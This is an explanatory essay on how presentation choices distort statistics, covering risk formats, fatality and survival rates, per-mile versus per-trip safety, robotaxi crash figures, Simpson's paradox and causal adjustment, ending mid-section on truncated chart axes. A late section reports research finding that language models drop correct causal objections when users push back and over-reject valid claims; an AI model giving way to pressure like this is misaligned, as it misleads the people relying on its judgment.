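Evidence is mixed on whether the size of the denominator changes how people perceive a risk. Ancker, Benda and colleagues (2025), in *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, review experiments on how lay readers respond to a single health risk. In two studies by Yamagishi, people's feelings about a risk depended more on the numerator than on the denominator. In another experiment, people saw the chances of four side effects as grids of symbols, with larger or smaller denominators. The larger grids made them more worried about the two rare side effects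 but made no difference for the two more common ones. Only one of five further findings on how likely an event seemed showed any effect of the denominator.

The evidence on writing a risk as "1 in X" is much stronger. People tend to see 1 in 10 as a bigger risk than 10 in 100 or 10%, and 16 of the 22 findings on this in a review by Ancker and colleagues showed the effect, some only under certain conditions. Denominator neglect can't explain it, since a reader who looked only at the numerator would find 10 in 100 more alarming than 1 in 10. The review also found at least moderate evidence that the format affects people's behaviour or intentions, as it did for only a few others, including anecdotes and framing. For most other formats, researchers have shown effects on perception at most.

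Bonner, Trevena and colleagues (2021), in *Current Best Practice for Presenting Probabilities in Patient Decision Aids*, describe the effect as small but consistent, and advise against the format partly because it makes risks hard to compare. A reader has to notice that 1 in 50 is a smaller risk than 1 in 20, even though 50 is the larger number. The inspection programme's baseline of 4 serious failures per 10,000 site-years equals 1 in 2,500. If the health findings carry over to industrial accidents, writing it as 1 in 2,500 would help an advocate of the programme.

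A reader may also misunderstand the denominator. Bonner and colleagues give the example of a doctor who tells a patient that the antidepressant fluoxetine carries a "30–50% chance" of a sexual problem. The doctor means that 30% to 50% of patients on the drug will have one, but the patient may expect a problem in 30% of her own sexual encounters.

### Deaths per case and deaths per infection

A presenter can also change a rate by changing who is counted in the denominator. In a hypothetical outbreak, a virus infects 10,000 people, tests confirm 2,000 of those infections, and 100 people die, all of them confirmed cases. The *case fatality rate*, deaths divided by confirmed cases, is 5%. The *infection fatality rate*, deaths divided by everyone infected, is 1%.

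If the health service had tested more widely and confirmed 4,000 infections, the case fatality rate would have been 2.5%, although the virus would have killed the same number of people. A minister could present the lower rate as evidence of better treatment. Two countries with equally good hospitals could also report very different rates because one tests only people who are seriously ill and the other tests anyone with a cough.

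The infection fatality rate measures how dangerous it would be to catch the virus, which is what most healthy people want to know. It is harder to calculate than the case fatality rate because it requires an estimate of how many infections went unconfirmed. The case fatality rate requires only two published counts, and may be more useful to a hospital planning for patients like those it already sees. It misleads readers who take it as the risk to anyone who gets infected.

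### Survival and mortality

Cancer survival and mortality rates have different denominators. Five-year survival is the share of people diagnosed with a cancer who are still alive five years later. Mortality is the share of the whole population that dies of the cancer in a given period. Screening changes who receives a diagnosis and when, so it can raise survival without preventing or delaying any deaths.

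*Do Physicians Understand Cancer Screening Statistics?* (Wegwarth, Schwartz and colleagues, 2012) explains one way that screening can raise survival rates without prolonging life, known as *lead-time bias*. If a group of patients learn that they have cancer at 67, when symptoms appear, and all die at 70, their five-year survival is 0%. If screening had found the same cancers at 60 and the patients had still died at 70, their five-year survival would have been 100%. They would have known about the disease for seven more years but lived no longer.

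The second way is *overdiagnosis*, which means finding cancers that would never have caused any trouble. Suppose that 1,000 people have a progressive cancer and 400 of them are alive after five years, so the survival rate is 40%. Screening then finds another 2,000 people with harmless cancers, all of whom survive. Now 2,400 of 3,000 patients are alive after five years, so the survival rate has doubled to 80%, even though the number of deaths is still 600.

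In 2007 Rudy Giuliani, then running for US president, said his chance of surviving prostate cancer was 82% in the United States but would have been 44% in England, "under socialized medicine". *Chances and risks in medical risk communication* attributes the gap to prostate screening, which was available in the United States but not in Britain.

The United States has a higher survival rate for thyroid cancer than the UK, but also a higher death rate. Oke, Brown and colleagues (2023), in *Deceptive measures of progress in the NHS long-term plan for cancer*, report five-year survival of 98% in the United States and 87% in the UK. The age-adjusted death rates are 3.0 per million people in the United States and 2.4 per million in the UK. In South Korea, ultrasound screening multiplied thyroid cancer diagnoses by 15 in a decade. Nearly all of the extra patients survived, and a medical tourism website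 advertised the world's highest survival rate. Oke and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had benefited from the screening, though many people had unnecessary surgery.

Targets based on diagnosed cases have the same weakness. In 2019 the UK's health secretary announced that by 2028 the share of cancers diagnosed at an early stage would rise from about 50% to 75%, and that 55,000 more people a year would survive for five years. In the United States, the early-stage share of breast cancers had already risen from 55% to 75% after mammography became widespread, while the rate of late-stage cancer stayed about the same. If 55 of 100 diagnosed cancers are early and screening finds 80 more early ones, the early share rises to 135 out of 180, or 75%, while the number of late cancers stays at 45. Oke and colleagues recommend tracking late-stage cancers and deaths per head of population instead.

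### Physicians and survival rates

Wegwarth and colleagues surveyed 412 primary care physicians in the United States about two hypothetical screening tests. One raised five-year survival from 68% to 99%. The other cut cancer deaths from 2 to 1.6 per 1,000 people. Only the second result was evidence that a test saves lives, but 69% of the physicians said they would definitely recommend the first test and 23% the second.

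Some of that gap may come from the size of the numbers, since a rise from 68% to 99% looks far more impressive than a fall from 2 to 1.6 per 1,000. But the physicians also confused the measures when asked the general question of what proves that a screening test saves lives. Better survival was accepted as proof by 76%, lower mortality in a randomised trial by 81%, and finding more cancers by 47%. The survey recorded what physicians said they would recommend, not what they did with patients, and the descriptions gave no information about harms.

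Oke and colleagues regard survival rates as a perfectly valid measure in a randomised trial of a treatment. The patients are diagnosed before the trial begins, so the treatment can't change who is in the denominator.

Mortality rates can also mislead. Deaths from lung cancer may fall because fewer people smoke, even if doctors have become no better at treating it. Maruvka, Tang and Michor (2014), in *On the Validity of Using Increases in 5-Year Survival Rates*, therefore propose dividing mortality by incidence, the rate of new diagnoses, and argue that survival tracks progress after adjusting for incidence. Dividing by incidence corrects for the decline in smoking, but it puts diagnosed cases back in the denominator. In the overdiagnosis example, deaths per diagnosis would fall from 60% to 20% even though 600 people die in both cases.

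A randomised trial of screening avoids both difficulties by comparing deaths among everyone offered screening with deaths among everyone not offered it, whether or not they were diagnosed. The presenter still has to choose which deaths to count. Oke and colleagues note that trials of screening for lung, colon and prostate cancer reduced deaths from the target cancer but not deaths from all causes. Screening may have caused some deaths, or the trials may have been too small to show a fall in total deaths, since any one cancer accounts for a small part of them. Settling the question for a single cancer would mean following hundreds of thousands of people for a decade or more.

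## Safety per mile, per trip and per hour

A safety rate is a count of harmful events, such as crashes or deaths, divided by an *exposure unit*, such as miles, hours or trips. Multiplying a rate per mile by the length of a trip gives the rate per trip, and multiplying it by the speed in miles per hour gives the rate per hour. Planes go much farther per trip and much faster than cars, so a presenter can change how the two compare by changing the unit.

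In an invented example, cars have 5 deaths per billion passenger miles and planes have 0.1. The car trip is 10 miles at 30 mph, and the plane trip is 1,000 miles at 500 mph.

| Deaths per billion passenger... | Car | Plane | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| miles | 5 | 0.1 | Plane 50 times safer |
| hours | 150 | 50 | Plane 3 times safer |
| trips | 50 | 100 | Plane twice as dangerous |

The rate per mile suits someone choosing between driving and flying to a city 1,000 miles away, because they have to cover the distance either way. They should also count the drives to and from the airports, since two 10-mile drives carry as much risk as the flight. Someone deciding whether to travel at all needs the risk of the whole trip, which is higher for a weekend away by plane than for a visit to friends across town. Rates per hour suit choices about how to spend time. On these numbers, a taxi driver would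 face three times the risk of a pilot who worked the same hours.

The conversions assume that every mile is equally dangerous. If most of a plane's risk comes from take-off and landing, a 200-mile flight is nearly as risky as a 1,000-mile one, so the average rate per mile understates the short flight's risk.

### Real death rates

In *Comparing the Fatality Risks in United States Transportation Across Modes*, Savage (2013) calculated that in 2000–2009 there were 7.28 deaths per billion passenger miles in cars and light trucks, 3.17 on local ferries and 212.57 on motorcycles. According to Legally Sociable's *Large disparities in risk of death across American transportation modes* (2022), the risk of death per mile in a car was 30 times that on urban rail and 66 times that on a bus, and planes were the safest.

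Those ratios imply about 0.11 deaths per billion passenger miles by bus, so a bus journey of more than 660 miles is riskier than a 10-mile drive. An urban train trip would have to be 300 miles long to match the risk of that drive, and no urban train goes that far. Changing the unit from miles to trips can therefore reverse the ranking for long-distance travel, but is unlikely to do so for travel within a city. Motorcycles are so much more dangerous that they rank last by almost any unit.

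Official figures often use vehicle miles, which count a mile once however many people are on board. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Fatality Rates by Mode* gives 1.1 highway deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 2013, down from 2.1 in 1990. A bus with 30 passengers covers 30 passenger miles in every vehicle mile, so switching to passenger miles makes it look 30 times safer. The deaths counted also differ between modes. Savage's rates leave out pedestrians, for example, and the Federal Highway Administration's *Freight Facts and Figures 2013* (2013) advises caution in comparing modes because their definitions of a fatality differ significantly.

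### Waymo's record

Companies that sell automated driving usually report safety per mile. The robotaxi company Waymo publishes the following comparison, which covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
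| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

The last row amounts to about 3 crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo uses human crash rates from the same areas, gives more weight to the places where its cars drive most, and counts its own crashes regardless of who was at fault.

Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US car insurers fund, also found a much lower crash rate for driverless Waymo cars than for human drivers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) covered about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. Waymo crashes that people would probably or possibly have reported to the police occurred 1.28 times per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. Its rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower.

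About half of the Waymo cars in those crashes were empty. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that empty cars can lower the injury rate, because fewer people are there to get hurt. Waymo replies that it also counts people hurt outside its cars. It adds that airbag crashes, which don't depend on anyone being inside, fell by about as much as injuries.

Empty cars also matter for the choice of exposure unit. If half of Waymo's miles were empty, its 1.28 crashes per million vehicle miles would be 2.56 per million miles with a rider. Assuming private cars almost never drive empty, the reduction would then shrink from 68% to about 37%. The rate per vehicle mile is the relevant one for a pedestrian judging the danger from an approaching Waymo, but a city deciding whether robotaxis should replace private cars needs something closer to the rate per mile with a rider.

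Waymo argues that its service would have to raise total mileage by more than 80% to cause a net increase in crashes. This figure is miscalculated and partly understates the company's case. With an injury-crash rate 82% lower than human drivers', Waymo could drive up to 5.6 miles for each human-driven mile it replaced before injury crashes rose. But robotaxi trips that replace train journeys, or that people would not otherwise have made, add some crashes however low the rate.

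### What counts as a crash

Until June 2025, US regulators required companies to report almost any contact involving a driverless car, while human drivers often don't report even substantial crashes. Teoh and colleagues therefore read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Their counts for driverless Waymo cars differ greatly depending on whether they include every reported incident or only those that meet this test.

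| Crashes included | Number | Per million miles | Compared with the human rate of 4.06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in the federal reports that met the study's criteria | 372 | 7.4 | 83% higher |
| Probably or possibly reportable to police | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| Probably reportable only | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |

The first comparison is unfair to Waymo because it compares every robotaxi crash, however minor, with only the human crashes that were reported to the police. Teoh and colleagues used the second comparison, which may still be slightly unfair to Waymo because many of the crashes they included did not involve the police.

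*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites a peer-reviewed comparison by Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, which covered 7.1 million miles. It found that the company's rate of injury crashes was 80% lower than the human benchmark and its rate of police-reported crashes was 55% lower. An advocate could quote the first figure and a critic the second, although both come from the same cars and miles.

Waymo also raises the injury rate for human drivers to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles instead of 3.77, and Waymo's reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. The correction is reasonable, but the 32% is a national estimate and the true share may differ between cities.

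Two defensible estimates of the human injury-crash rate in San Francisco differ about fivefold. Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27 per million miles, while Waymo puts it at 6.71. The IIHS figure covers a wider urban area and includes only crashes reported to the police. Waymo's is weighted towards the busier streets its cars use and includes the correction for unreported crashes. Waymo's own injury-crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate on the IIHS figures and 90% lower on Waymo's. For all police-reportable crashes, Teoh and colleagues found a reduction of 35% in San Francisco, compared with 76% in Phoenix. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain the difference.

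Another error is comparing a rate of crashes with a rate of crashed vehicles. In 2022, US police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Robotaxi figures count the company's crashed vehicles, so comparing them with 1.9 instead of 3.3 makes robotaxis look about 1.8 times as dangerous as they should.

### The mix of roads

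Waymo's cars stayed off freeways during the IIHS study, so Teoh and colleagues excluded freeways from the human drivers' data too. Road type is a bigger problem for driver-assistance systems, because drivers choose where to switch them on. *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* (Goodall, 2023) examined Tesla's claims for Autopilot, which steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road.

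For the first quarter of 2021, Tesla reported 23.9 crashes per 100 million miles with Autopilot on and 48.8 with only active safety features such as automatic emergency braking. Autopilot's rate was therefore 51% lower. But a study of 28 cars, mostly Teslas, suggested that 93% of Autopilot miles were on freeways, compared with 30% of miles driven manually. A study of 3,500 drivers found 2.01 times as many crashes per mile on other roads as on freeways.

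If Autopilot's freeway crash rate is f, its overall rate is

0.93f + 0.07 × 2.01f = 23.9

This gives about 22 crashes per 100 million miles on freeways and 45 elsewhere. Goodall recalculated the Autopilot and manual rates for drivers who do 28% of their miles on freeways. Autopilot's rate rose to 38.6 and the manual rate to 49.5, a gap of 22%. Across eleven quarters, the adjustment reduced the average gap from 43% to 10%, and in two of them Autopilot's adjusted rate was higher than the manual rate.

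The result depends heavily on the 2.01 figure, which comes from crashes that were severe or serious enough to report to the police, whereas Tesla counts crashes in which an airbag or similar restraint deployed. In the larger study, airbag crashes were about as common per mile on freeways (29 per 100 million) as elsewhere (26). Adjusting with those rates would leave Tesla's original gap almost unchanged, but they are based on only about nine crashes, too few for a reliable adjustment. Goodall's work shows that road type could explain most of Autopilot's apparent advantage, but it doesn't establish how much of the advantage road type did explain.

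Tesla now reports results by road type for its newer system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which also needs a driver's constant attention. Tesla's *Article 39*, its evidence for European regulators, reports that major collisions are 40% to 69% less common with FSD than in manually driven Teslas with active safety features, depending on road type. Separating road types answers part of the objection, but the company acknowledges that it did not control for traffic, weather or time of day, and that drivers may choose to use FSD in easier conditions. The figures also measure FSD and its human supervisor together, so they don't show how the system would perform alone.

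### The cars and the drivers

According to Tesla's figures from early 2026, FSD had one major collision every 5.3 million miles (Teslarati, 2026; Drive Tesla Canada, *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*, 2026). How good that rate is depends on the comparison group.

| Comparison group | Miles per major collision | FSD's collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Teslas driven manually, with active safety | 2.2 million | 59% lower |
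| Teslas driven manually, without active safety | 855,000 | 84% lower |
| US average | 660,000 | 88% lower |

The last row makes FSD look safest, but it mixes the effect of FSD with the effects of driving a newer car and being the kind of person who buys a Tesla. Tesla calls the comparison with its own manually driven cars "the most direct and statistically valid". It defends the national average as a supplement and lists several limitations of that average, including unreported crashes.

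Miles per crash are also harder to compare than crashes per mile. Going from 250,000 to 500,000 miles per crash halves the crash rate, from 4 to 2 per million miles. Going from 750,000 to 1 million adds the same 250,000 miles but cuts the rate by only 25%.

Tesla has changed its manual baseline before. In January 2023 it merged manual driving with and without active safety features into one category and revised its past figures. For the first quarter of 2021, the old rates were 48.8 crashes per 100 million miles without Autopilot but with active safety features, and 102.2 with neither. The merged rate was 101.6. Goodall (2024), in *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates*, points out that this merged rate would make sense only if hardly anyone drove with active safety features on, although automatic emergency braking turns on automatically at the start of every drive. Autopilot's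 revised rate of 21.6 was 79% lower than the merged rate, but would have been 56% lower than the old rate with active safety features. Goodall could not tell whether Tesla had classified crashes differently or left some out, because Tesla did not publish the crash counts and mileages.

The age of the comparison cars seems to matter much less for Waymo. In a study with the insurer Swiss Re covering over 25 million miles, Waymo reports 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for all human-driven cars. Against human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, the differences were 86% and 90%.

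Some critics object to using the average driver as the benchmark. Goodall (2021), in *Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks for Automated Vehicles*, notes that national crash rates include drunk and distracted driving. Suppose drunk drivers cover 2% of all miles and crash ten times as often as sober ones. The average crash rate would then be 18% above the sober rate. A robotaxi that matched the average would crash more often than a sober driver, though Waymo's 82% reduction would still be about 79% against sober drivers. Waymo says that its comparison measures the effect on roads as they are, and that nobody has good data on how many miles people drive drunk.

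Critics face the same choices when they calculate their own ratios. Tesla's robotaxis in Austin had 14 crashes in about 800,000 miles, a rate that Fortune (2026) presented as either four or eight times the human rate. The lower ratio uses Tesla's figure of one minor collision every 229,000 miles, and the higher one uses a national estimate of one crash every 500,000 miles. Teoh and colleagues' human rate for Austin's non-freeway roads would give a ratio of about five. All three ratios put the robotaxis' crash rate above the human rate, but the exact multiple means little because the benchmarks may not count the same kinds of crash as the 14.

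### When nothing has happened yet

A fleet with no crashes of a given kind has an observed rate of zero, but its true rate may be higher. If crashes happen independently at an average rate r per mile, the chance of none in n miles is e^(−rn). That chance falls to 5% when rn is about 3, so the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

Waymo recorded no crashes with serious injuries or deaths in Los Angeles, Austin or Atlanta, so it lists its rate of such crashes as 100% lower than the human rate in all three. The table applies the rule to each city.

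| City | Waymo miles | Crashes expected at the human rate | Human rate per million miles | Upper bound for Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 10 | 0.15 | 0.045 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 3.6 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 1.9 | 0.22 | 0.35 |

In Los Angeles, the zero is good evidence that Waymo's crash rate is at least 70% lower than that of human drivers. In Atlanta, it is compatible with a rate more than 50% higher. Waymo's charts include confidence intervals, but someone who hears only "100% lower" would think the evidence equally strong in both cities. The zeros could also rise, since Waymo leaves a crash out of this category until it obtains the police report.

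Deaths are rarer still. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in Waymo's 50 million miles, where human drivers would have been involved in about one. The upper bound on Waymo's rate is 0.06 per million miles, nearly three times the human rate of 0.02. Waymo says even 271 million miles are not enough to test its effect on deaths separately.

Units are easy to confuse in per-mile rates. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives an upper bound of 0.42 deaths per 100 million miles for a fleet that had no deaths in 7.14 million miles. The rule of three gives 0.42 per million miles, or 42 per 100 million. The published figure would mean the fleet was safer than the US average of 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, but the correct bound allows a rate up to 38 times that average.

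A count of zero can still be informative if the event is common enough. Tesla reported no highway collisions in 26.0 million miles with FSD in five European countries, compared with 88 in 266.8 million miles of manual driving with active safety features, according to EVwire (2026). At the manual rate of 0.33 per million miles, FSD would have had between eight and nine collisions. The upper bound on the FSD rate is 0.12 per million miles, about 65% below the manual rate, so luck is an unlikely explanation for the difference. However, drivers may have been switching FSD on when the road was easy.

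## Totals and subgroups that point in opposite directions

Autopilot's crash rate may have looked low partly because drivers mostly used it on freeways. A difference like this in the mix of cases can even make one option do worse than another overall when it does better in every subgroup, which is called *Simpson's paradox*.

A well-known example is *Comparison of treatment of renal calculi by open surgery, percutaneous nephrolithotomy* (Charig, Webb and colleagues, 1986), a study of treatments for kidney stones. Open surgery and percutaneous nephrolithotomy, a keyhole operation, each had 350 patients. An operation counted as a success if the stones were gone or smaller than 2 mm three months later.

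| Successful operations | Open surgery | Keyhole surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large stones | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All patients | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Open surgery did better than keyhole surgery with both small and large stones. It did worse overall because 75% of its patients had large stones, which are harder to treat, compared with 23% of keyhole patients. Chance could plausibly have produced any of the three differences, so the figures are more useful as an illustration of the paradox than as evidence for either operation.

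### Why the total reverses

A total success rate is a weighted average of the subgroup rates, and the weights are the shares of patients in each subgroup:

Total = (share with small stones × success rate for small stones) + (share with large stones × success rate for large stones)

Open surgery: 0.249 × 93.1% + 0.751 × 73.0% = 78.0%

Keyhole surgery: 0.771 × 86.7% + 0.229 × 68.8% = 82.6%

If both operations were used on the same mix of small and large stones, open surgery would have the higher overall success rate, because it succeeds more often with each size. Among all 700 patients, 51% had small stones. With that mix, open surgery would succeed 83% of the time and keyhole surgery 78%, almost exactly the reverse of the published totals.

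The gap between the totals has two parts. Write w for a subgroup's share of patients and r for its success rate, with A for open surgery and B for keyhole surgery. Adding up over the subgroups,

Total A − Total B = Σ w_A(r_A − r_B) + Σ (w_A − w_B)r_B

The first sum is open surgery's advantage for the patients who had it, 4.8 percentage points. The second is its disadvantage from having more patients with large stones, 9.4 points. Open surgery's overall success rate is therefore 4.6 points lower.

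Unequal weights are necessary for a reversal but not sufficient. An average always lies between the numbers that go into it, so open surgery could have a lower overall success rate only because its rate with large stones (73%) was below keyhole surgery's rate with small ones (87%). The size of the stone had to matter more than the choice of operation. This is not a contradiction, and according to *When Numbers Mislead Us* (2025), Edward Simpson, who described the effect in 1951, did not consider it a paradox.

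### Berkeley admissions

For autumn 1973, the University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44% of the 8,442 men and 35% of the 4,321 women who applied for graduate study, according to DePaul University's *Gender Bias in Berkeley Grad School Admissions*. Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell (*Science*, 1975) found a small bias in favour of women once they accounted for the departments people applied to. Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998) give the figures for the six largest departments in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*.

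| Department | Men admitted | Women admitted | Men who applied | Women who applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 82% | 825 | 108 |
| B | 63% | 68% | 560 | 25 |
| C | 37% | 34% | 325 | 593 |
| D | 33% | 35% | 417 | 375 |
| E | 28% | 24% | 191 | 393 |
| F | 6% | 7% | 373 | 341 |
| Total | 45% | 30% | 2,691 | 1,835 |

About half of the men but only 7% of the women applied to departments A and B, which admitted nearly two-thirds of their applicants. To remove the effect of this difference, Freedman and colleagues weighted each department's admission rates for men and women by its total number of applicants. The weighted average admission rate was 39% for men and 43% for women.

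Men did better in departments C and E, so this is not a perfect case of Simpson's paradox, and the adjusted result depends on the weights. The rates are equal, at 30%, if the departments are weighted by where women applied, but women lead by 51% to 45% if they are weighted by where men applied. Nearly all of the 4-point lead that Freedman and colleagues found comes from department A. In the other five departments combined, their method gives both sexes a rate of about 33%.

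### Covid-19 deaths in Italy and China

In early March 2020, the case fatality rate for Covid-19 was 4.4% in Italy, compared with 2.3% in a large Chinese study from February. But *Simpson's paradox in Covid-19 case fatality rates* (von Kügelgen, Gresele and Schölkopf, 2020) found that Italy had the lower rate in every age group from 10 upwards, and that both rates were zero for younger children. Nearly 60% of Italy's confirmed cases were in people aged 60 or over, compared with 31% of China's.

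They then calculated that China's overall rate would have been about 1.5% if it had kept its own mix of ages but had Italy's death rate at each age. If it had kept its own death rates but had Italy's mix of ages, the rate would have been about 5.6%.

A 55-year-old with a confirmed infection would have cared most about the rates for people in their fifties, which were 0.2% in Italy and 1.3% in China. A journalist describing how deadly the outbreak had been among confirmed cases would have needed the totals. Neither comparison is entirely reliable, since case fatality depends on who gets tested, and some of Italy's recent patients may have died after the count. Italy's advantage disappeared within weeks. From about mid-March, when reports described hospitals in the north as close to collapse, applying Italy's death rates at each age to China's cases would have raised China's total instead of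 lowering it.

### One table with two right answers

The numbers alone can't show whether to use the total or the subgroups. The fractions in the next table come from *When Numbers Mislead Us*, and the drug is fictional.

| Patients who recovered | With the drug | Without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 36 of 60 (60%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| Group 2 | 4 of 20 (20%) | 18 of 60 (30%) |
| Total | 40 of 80 (50%) | 32 of 80 (40%) |

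Suppose group 1 is men, group 2 is women, and patients chose whether to take the drug. Men were more likely to take it and more likely to recover with or without it. The subgroup results then show the drug's effect correctly, assuming nothing else differs between those who took it and those who didn't. The drug lowers the chance of recovery by 10 points for both sexes, and it looks helpful overall only because most of the people who took it were men.

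Now suppose researchers assigned the drug at random, and it works by lowering blood pressure. Group 1 is patients whose blood pressure was low after treatment, and group 2 is those whose pressure was still high. The drug moved many patients into group 1, where recovery is more likely. The total is now the right comparison, and it shows that the drug raises the chance of recovery from 40% to 50%. Comparing patients with the same blood pressure would leave out the drug's main benefit. It would also bias the result against the drug, because patients who had low blood pressure without it may have been healthier to begin with.

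The statisticians Dennis Lindley and Melvin Novick made a similar argument in 1981, using the same numbers for patients grouped by sex and for plants grouped by height. They preferred the subgroups for the patients and the total for the plants, because a plant's variety affects how tall it grows. They justified these choices by asking which past cases could be treated as interchangeable with a new patient or plant, and avoided basing the answer on causation.

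### Pearl's causal rule

The computer scientist Judea Pearl bases the choice between the total and the subgroups on causes. To find the whole effect of a treatment, an analyst should adjust for a common cause of the treatment and the outcome, such as sex in the first story, but not for a step through which the treatment works, such as blood pressure in the second.

Pearl's general version of the rule, the *back-door criterion*, uses a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect. A set of variables is sufficient to adjust for if it meets two conditions:

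- The treatment does not affect any of the variables.
- Together they block every path between treatment and outcome that starts with an arrow pointing into the treatment.

In the first story, holding sex constant blocks the path drug ← sex → recovery. In the second story, blood pressure does not meet the first condition because the drug affects it. When the drug is assigned at random, no arrows point into it, so there is nothing to adjust for.

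*De-paradox Tree* (Teng and Lin, 2026) describes a real US job training programme whose participants earned less than non-participants overall, but more among both Black and non-Black people. Race was a common cause of enrolment and income, since Black people were more likely to join and had lower incomes because of existing disadvantages. An official who looked only at the totals might have closed a programme that was helping. Stone size probably plays the same role in the kidney stone data, since it was fixed before surgery and could affect both the choice of operation and the chance of success.

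Age in the Italian data and department at Berkeley are harder cases. Von Kügelgen and colleagues treat each as a step between cause and outcome, since a country affects how old its patients are, and an applicant's sex may affect which department they choose. Under the rule, the totals are the better measure of the whole effect. But someone asking whether departments treated men and women equally needs the departmental figures, because they want only the *direct effect*, the part that doesn't run through the choice of department. Even those figures could mislead, because equal admission rates would hide discrimination if the women who applied to a department were better qualified than the men.

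A third kind of variable is a common effect, and splitting the data by one can make unrelated things look linked. Du, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning*, give the example of two unrelated diseases that both put people in hospital. Among hospital patients, those without the first disease are more likely to have the second, because something must have put them there.

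*Simpson's Paradox* (2021) defends a non-causal account of the paradox, which it describes as a minority view, and argues that either table can be right for the same data, depending on the question. Arithmetic alone explains the reversal, but it can't show what a patient deciding whether to take the drug wants to know, which is what would happen with it and without it.

### Which level a presenter reports

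A company that sells keyhole instruments could truthfully advertise that keyhole surgery has a higher overall success rate than open surgery. A surgeon who prefers open surgery could truthfully reply that it works better for small stones and for large ones. The surgeon's claim is more useful to a patient who knows the size of their stone, but it leaves out cost. Charig and colleagues estimated that open surgery cost the National Health Service £3,500 per patient and keyhole surgery £1,861.

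Totals can also hide harm without a reversal. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) examined whether training a language model to reduce one kind of bias makes other kinds worse. The pooled scores showed no such effect, but separating the questions by context showed that bias had become significantly worse in ambiguous contexts for physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability. A developer who published only the pooled scores would be reporting accurate figures but leaving out this harm.

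A presenter who reports subgroups still has to choose which ones. Splitting the data by another variable can reverse the result again, and *Simpson's Paradox with Any Given Number of Factors* (2025) examines whether this could happen every time an analyst adds a variable. But the choice is not purely a matter of taste. *A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls* (2026) makes the same point about regression, where the effect being estimated and the causal structure limit which control variables belong.

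A reader who sees only totals should ask whether the groups differed in some way that affects the outcome, and whether anyone assigned the treatment at random. If only subgroups are shown, the reader should ask whether the treatment could have affected who ended up in each one. If the presenter gives the number of people in each subgroup as well as the rates, the reader can calculate the totals and see how they change when the subgroups are weighted differently.

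### Whether people and language models notice

It is unclear how often people notice a reversal without being warned about it. *VISPUR* (2023) tested a visual tool for spotting misleading associations with only 21 participants. They received about 20 minutes of background and training before being asked whether particular associations were spurious. People reading a news story or a company report get no such prompt.

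A language model's high score on causal questions doesn't necessarily mean it used the causal structure. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) examined CLadder, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions that each describe a set of causes and effects and give some probabilities. Current reasoning models regularly get more than 90% right. Removing the background and the description of what causes what lowered five leading models' accuracy by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. A simple classifier trained on superficial features of the questions reached 87%. Many of the questions can be answered by comparing two of the given probabilities, so the models may have ignored the causal structure because they didn't need it. They might still use it when the answer depends on it.

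Models may also abandon a correct answer. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (Chang, 2026) tested models on 454 cases from *CausalT5k* (Geng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), a larger benchmark whose ten types of trap include Simpson's paradox. Leading models rejected nearly all the unjustified claims about associations, but on claims about the effects of an action, they often dropped a correct objection when a user challenged it. Rejecting bad claims is also less impressive if a model rejects valid ones too, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did with 60% of the valid claims about associations.

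Du and colleagues came closer to testing whether models detect the problem unprompted. They gave ten models data with 15 kinds of pitfall, including Simpson's paradox. In the easiest questions on the paradox, they named the variable to adjust for and asked whether the paradox was present. In the hardest, they asked only whether the treatment affected the outcome. Across all 15 pitfalls, the best model, o4-mini, scored 61% on the easiest questions and 18% on the hardest. When it could write and run code, its scores were 57% and 33%. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do much better. The grading also covered more than detecting the pitfall, so 18% is not the share of pitfalls that o4-mini detected.

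The models also reported the paradox where it didn't exist. Du and colleagues gave them real data on Dutch research grants and asked whether the figures showed bias in favour of men. Every model they tested answered incorrectly, either attributing the raw gap to gender or citing Simpson's paradox. Women had not applied disproportionately to the more competitive fields, and there was no statistical evidence of bias within any field.

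## Truncated axes and other chart choices

A bar chart shows each value as the length of a bar, so readers can compare values by comparing lengths, but only if the axis starts at zero. An axis that starts anywhere else is called a *truncated axis*.

Suppose one hospital scores 82 for patient satisfaction and another scores 86, which is about 5% higher. On an axis that starts at 80, the bars are 2 and 6 units tall, so the second is three times as tall as the first.

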